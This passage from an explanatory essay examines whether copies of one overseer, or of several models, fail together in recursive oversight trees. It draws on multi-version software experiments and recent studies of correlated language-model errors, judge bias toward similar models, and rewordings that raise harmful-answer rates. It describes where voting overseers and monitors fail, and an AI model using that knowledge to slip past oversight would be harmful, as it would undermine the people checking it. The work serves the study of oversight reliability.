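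Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions even when average accuracy rises. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), it lowered accuracy on 57% of 198 difficult science questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because accuracy improved a lot on a few questions.

### When programmers make the same mistake

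Software engineers met this problem when they began to run several versions of a program and take a vote. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on the same input is

Σ q(x) θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, as Littlewood and Rushby explain, one program's failure is a sign that the input was difficult for the other too, even if the programmers never meet.

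The same formula covers two copies of one person. Two different people, A and B, each have their own θ, a case that Littlewood and Miller modelled for programs developed in different ways:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same questions hard, and negative if each is strong where the other is weak. Suppose A fails on 2% of technical questions and 0.2% of political ones, B's rates are the reverse, and a tree asks equal numbers of each. Two copies of A would fail together on about 20 questions in 100,000. A and B would fail together on about 4, fewer than the 12 expected if their failures were independent.

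In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether real programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

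At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a randomly chosen program failed about 702 of the million tests. At least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed the same test about 37 times, so a majority vote would have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once. When one program failed, a second had about a 1.8% chance of failing too, so these programs were closest to the middle row of the table.

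Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. A shared education doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved students from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

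The experiment covered only one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. But if different people working separately on a clear specification make the same mistakes, copies of one person will probably share even more of them.

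### How safety engineers allow for common causes

Safety engineers do not rely on duplication alone. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Hardware designers look for such common causes and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. In nuclear plants, separate protection channels often measure different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, so that a problem with one kind of measurement does not affect them all.

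Engineers often account for the remaining common causes with a "beta factor", an estimate of the share of failures that would affect every duplicate at once. About 5% of the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs would have survived a three-way vote. With a beta factor of 5%, about 56 of the example tree's 1,111 expected failures would remain, however many overseers voted.

Engineers can base a beta factor on records of similar equipment, but no such records exist for copies of a person. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are very low.

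### Shared errors in language models

In a working system, the overseers would be trained models, and there is now a lot of evidence that models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

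*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among 130 models. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. This is a bad sign for trees in which overseers check one another, because copies of one person are more alike than any other overseers would be.

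The closest evidence on copies comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi asked models each question eight times and measured how often two wrong answers from the same model matched. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models that can either reason before answering or answer at once. Across five sets of questions, their wrong answers matched 10% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 19% to 77% with it. Reasoning increased the matches for both models on all five sets.

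Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions that a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, but the remaining failures were more like bad inputs. If careful people follow the same pattern, choosing a better overseer would lower p but make voting less effective against the failures that remain.

Different models that vote together have similar problems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and calculated how many independent voters they were worth:

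effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

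This measure can be falsely reassuring when failures are rare. In the middle row of the table, φ is only about 0.01, so three overseers are worth 2.94 votes, but they fail together about 10,000 times as often as independent overseers would.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs predicted less than half as many shared failures. A computer marked the answers, so some of these apparent failures may be errors in the answer key or correct answers in an unexpected form.

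A vote can also reject a right answer that one of the voters gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Most of these studies used questions that models often get wrong, and multiple-choice questions make it easy for wrong answers to match. Nobody has measured whether one-in-a-million failures overlap as much, but there is no good reason to assume they are independent.

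### Changing the wording or the overseer's state

Christiano's suggestion that overseers vary their wording could move some questions from the bottom row of the table to the middle row. But rewording won't help if the meaning causes the failure, for example if a question contains a credible threat of torture that frightens the person reading it.

Rewording can also make a safe question dangerous. The worst of Angell and colleagues' 25 rewordings of one request raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Even if the other 24 were perfectly safe, three copies that each received one of the 25 at random would fail as a group about 0.04% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as a single copy with the original wording. Random rewording replaces the risk of one wording with the average risk of them all, so it helps only if the original might be unusually bad.

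Kohli found that changing the wording, reordering the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. But all nine judges received the same change each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every judge saw a different wording.

Designers could also vary the overseer's state by starting copies at different times of day, giving them different background reading, or asking one to argue against the obvious answer. Copies might then be less likely to fail together because of tiredness, mood or a particular way of seeing the problem. Starting every copy at the person's best hour would reduce the average risk, but every copy would then share whatever was on the person's mind at that hour. Whatever their state, copies would still tend to fail together on questions that require knowledge the person lacks.

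Experiments with models give this idea mixed support. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gave eight copies of a model 50 competition mathematics problems. When all eight had the same instructions, they solved an average of 39.3 by vote. When the copies used a mixture of strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, they solved 40, 40 and 38 with the three mixtures tested. These differences are well within the normal variation between runs, where scores ranged from 34 to 42. When all eight copies used the same alternative strategy, they solved between 36 and 39, so any benefit from variety had to make up for weaker individual answers.

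*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examines tasks in which models plan a sequence of steps. When the majority of one model's answers agreed on a wrong plan, a fresh run chose the same plan in 24 of 25 cases. A different procedure for generating plans led to the same wrong plan on 14 of the 15 tasks where the majority chose a wrong plan under both procedures. For another model, the second procedure repeated the first one's wrong choice on only 5 of 22 tasks. Designers would therefore have to test whether changing the procedure helps their particular overseer avoid repeating its errors.

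### Using several people

Designers could instead imitate several people, as Kosoy suggested. A commenter on Udell's paper pointed out that the "human" in a real project would probably be a group of researchers with software and outside advisers. Udell agreed that a research group with rules and tools might resist dangerous messages better than one person.

Suppose three people each have a set of bad inputs that makes up one in a million of the tree's questions. If the sets do not overlap, only one person fails at a time, and a vote with perfect recognition removes every failure. If all three share 10% of their bad inputs and the rest do not overlap, the example tree still has 111 expected failures. If they share 1%, it has about 11. Designers should therefore look for people with different weaknesses as well as low failure rates.

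Different people probably have different knowledge, politics, fears and professional habits, so an argument that exploits one person's religious upbringing or poor grasp of statistics may not persuade the others. When copies of one person all fall for the same argument, they agree with one another, and nobody has a reason to look more closely. If only one of three different people falls for it, the other two may object, and the tree can treat the disagreement as a warning and return no answer, even if there is no way to tell who is right.

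Some weaknesses are common to nearly everyone. In Raoelison and De Neys's study, 38 of 62 people kept getting the trick questions wrong. If those 38 were always wrong and everyone else always right, one randomly chosen person would be wrong 61% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong 67% of the time. People also have similar limits on memory and attention, and threats can frighten most of them. Even a varied group might have no reliable intuitions about Wei Dai's sentient creatures in a computer game.

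Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. This suggests that groups of people are more varied than groups of models. But the right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the weaknesses that all humans share.

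If different people vote at every node, an input causes a failure only if at least two of them fail on it. If a research group acts as one overseer and the tree uses copies of that group at every node, any input that makes the group fail will make every copy fail. A good group should fail on fewer inputs than any of its members would alone. Still, one persuaded member might persuade the rest before they vote, and people with different values may reject one another's good answers.

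If designers train imitations of three people from the same base model, the imitations may vary less than the people do, because all three may inherit that model's blind spots. Using different base models may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used models' internal activity to tell which claims they accepted as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families.

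Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, testers ask two overseers whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. If both overseers say yes to both questions, they must share an error. The method misses consistent errors, such as when both overseers accept only the false claim. An overseer fully convinced by a bad argument may well answer consistently, so the method would probably miss the shared failures that matter most.
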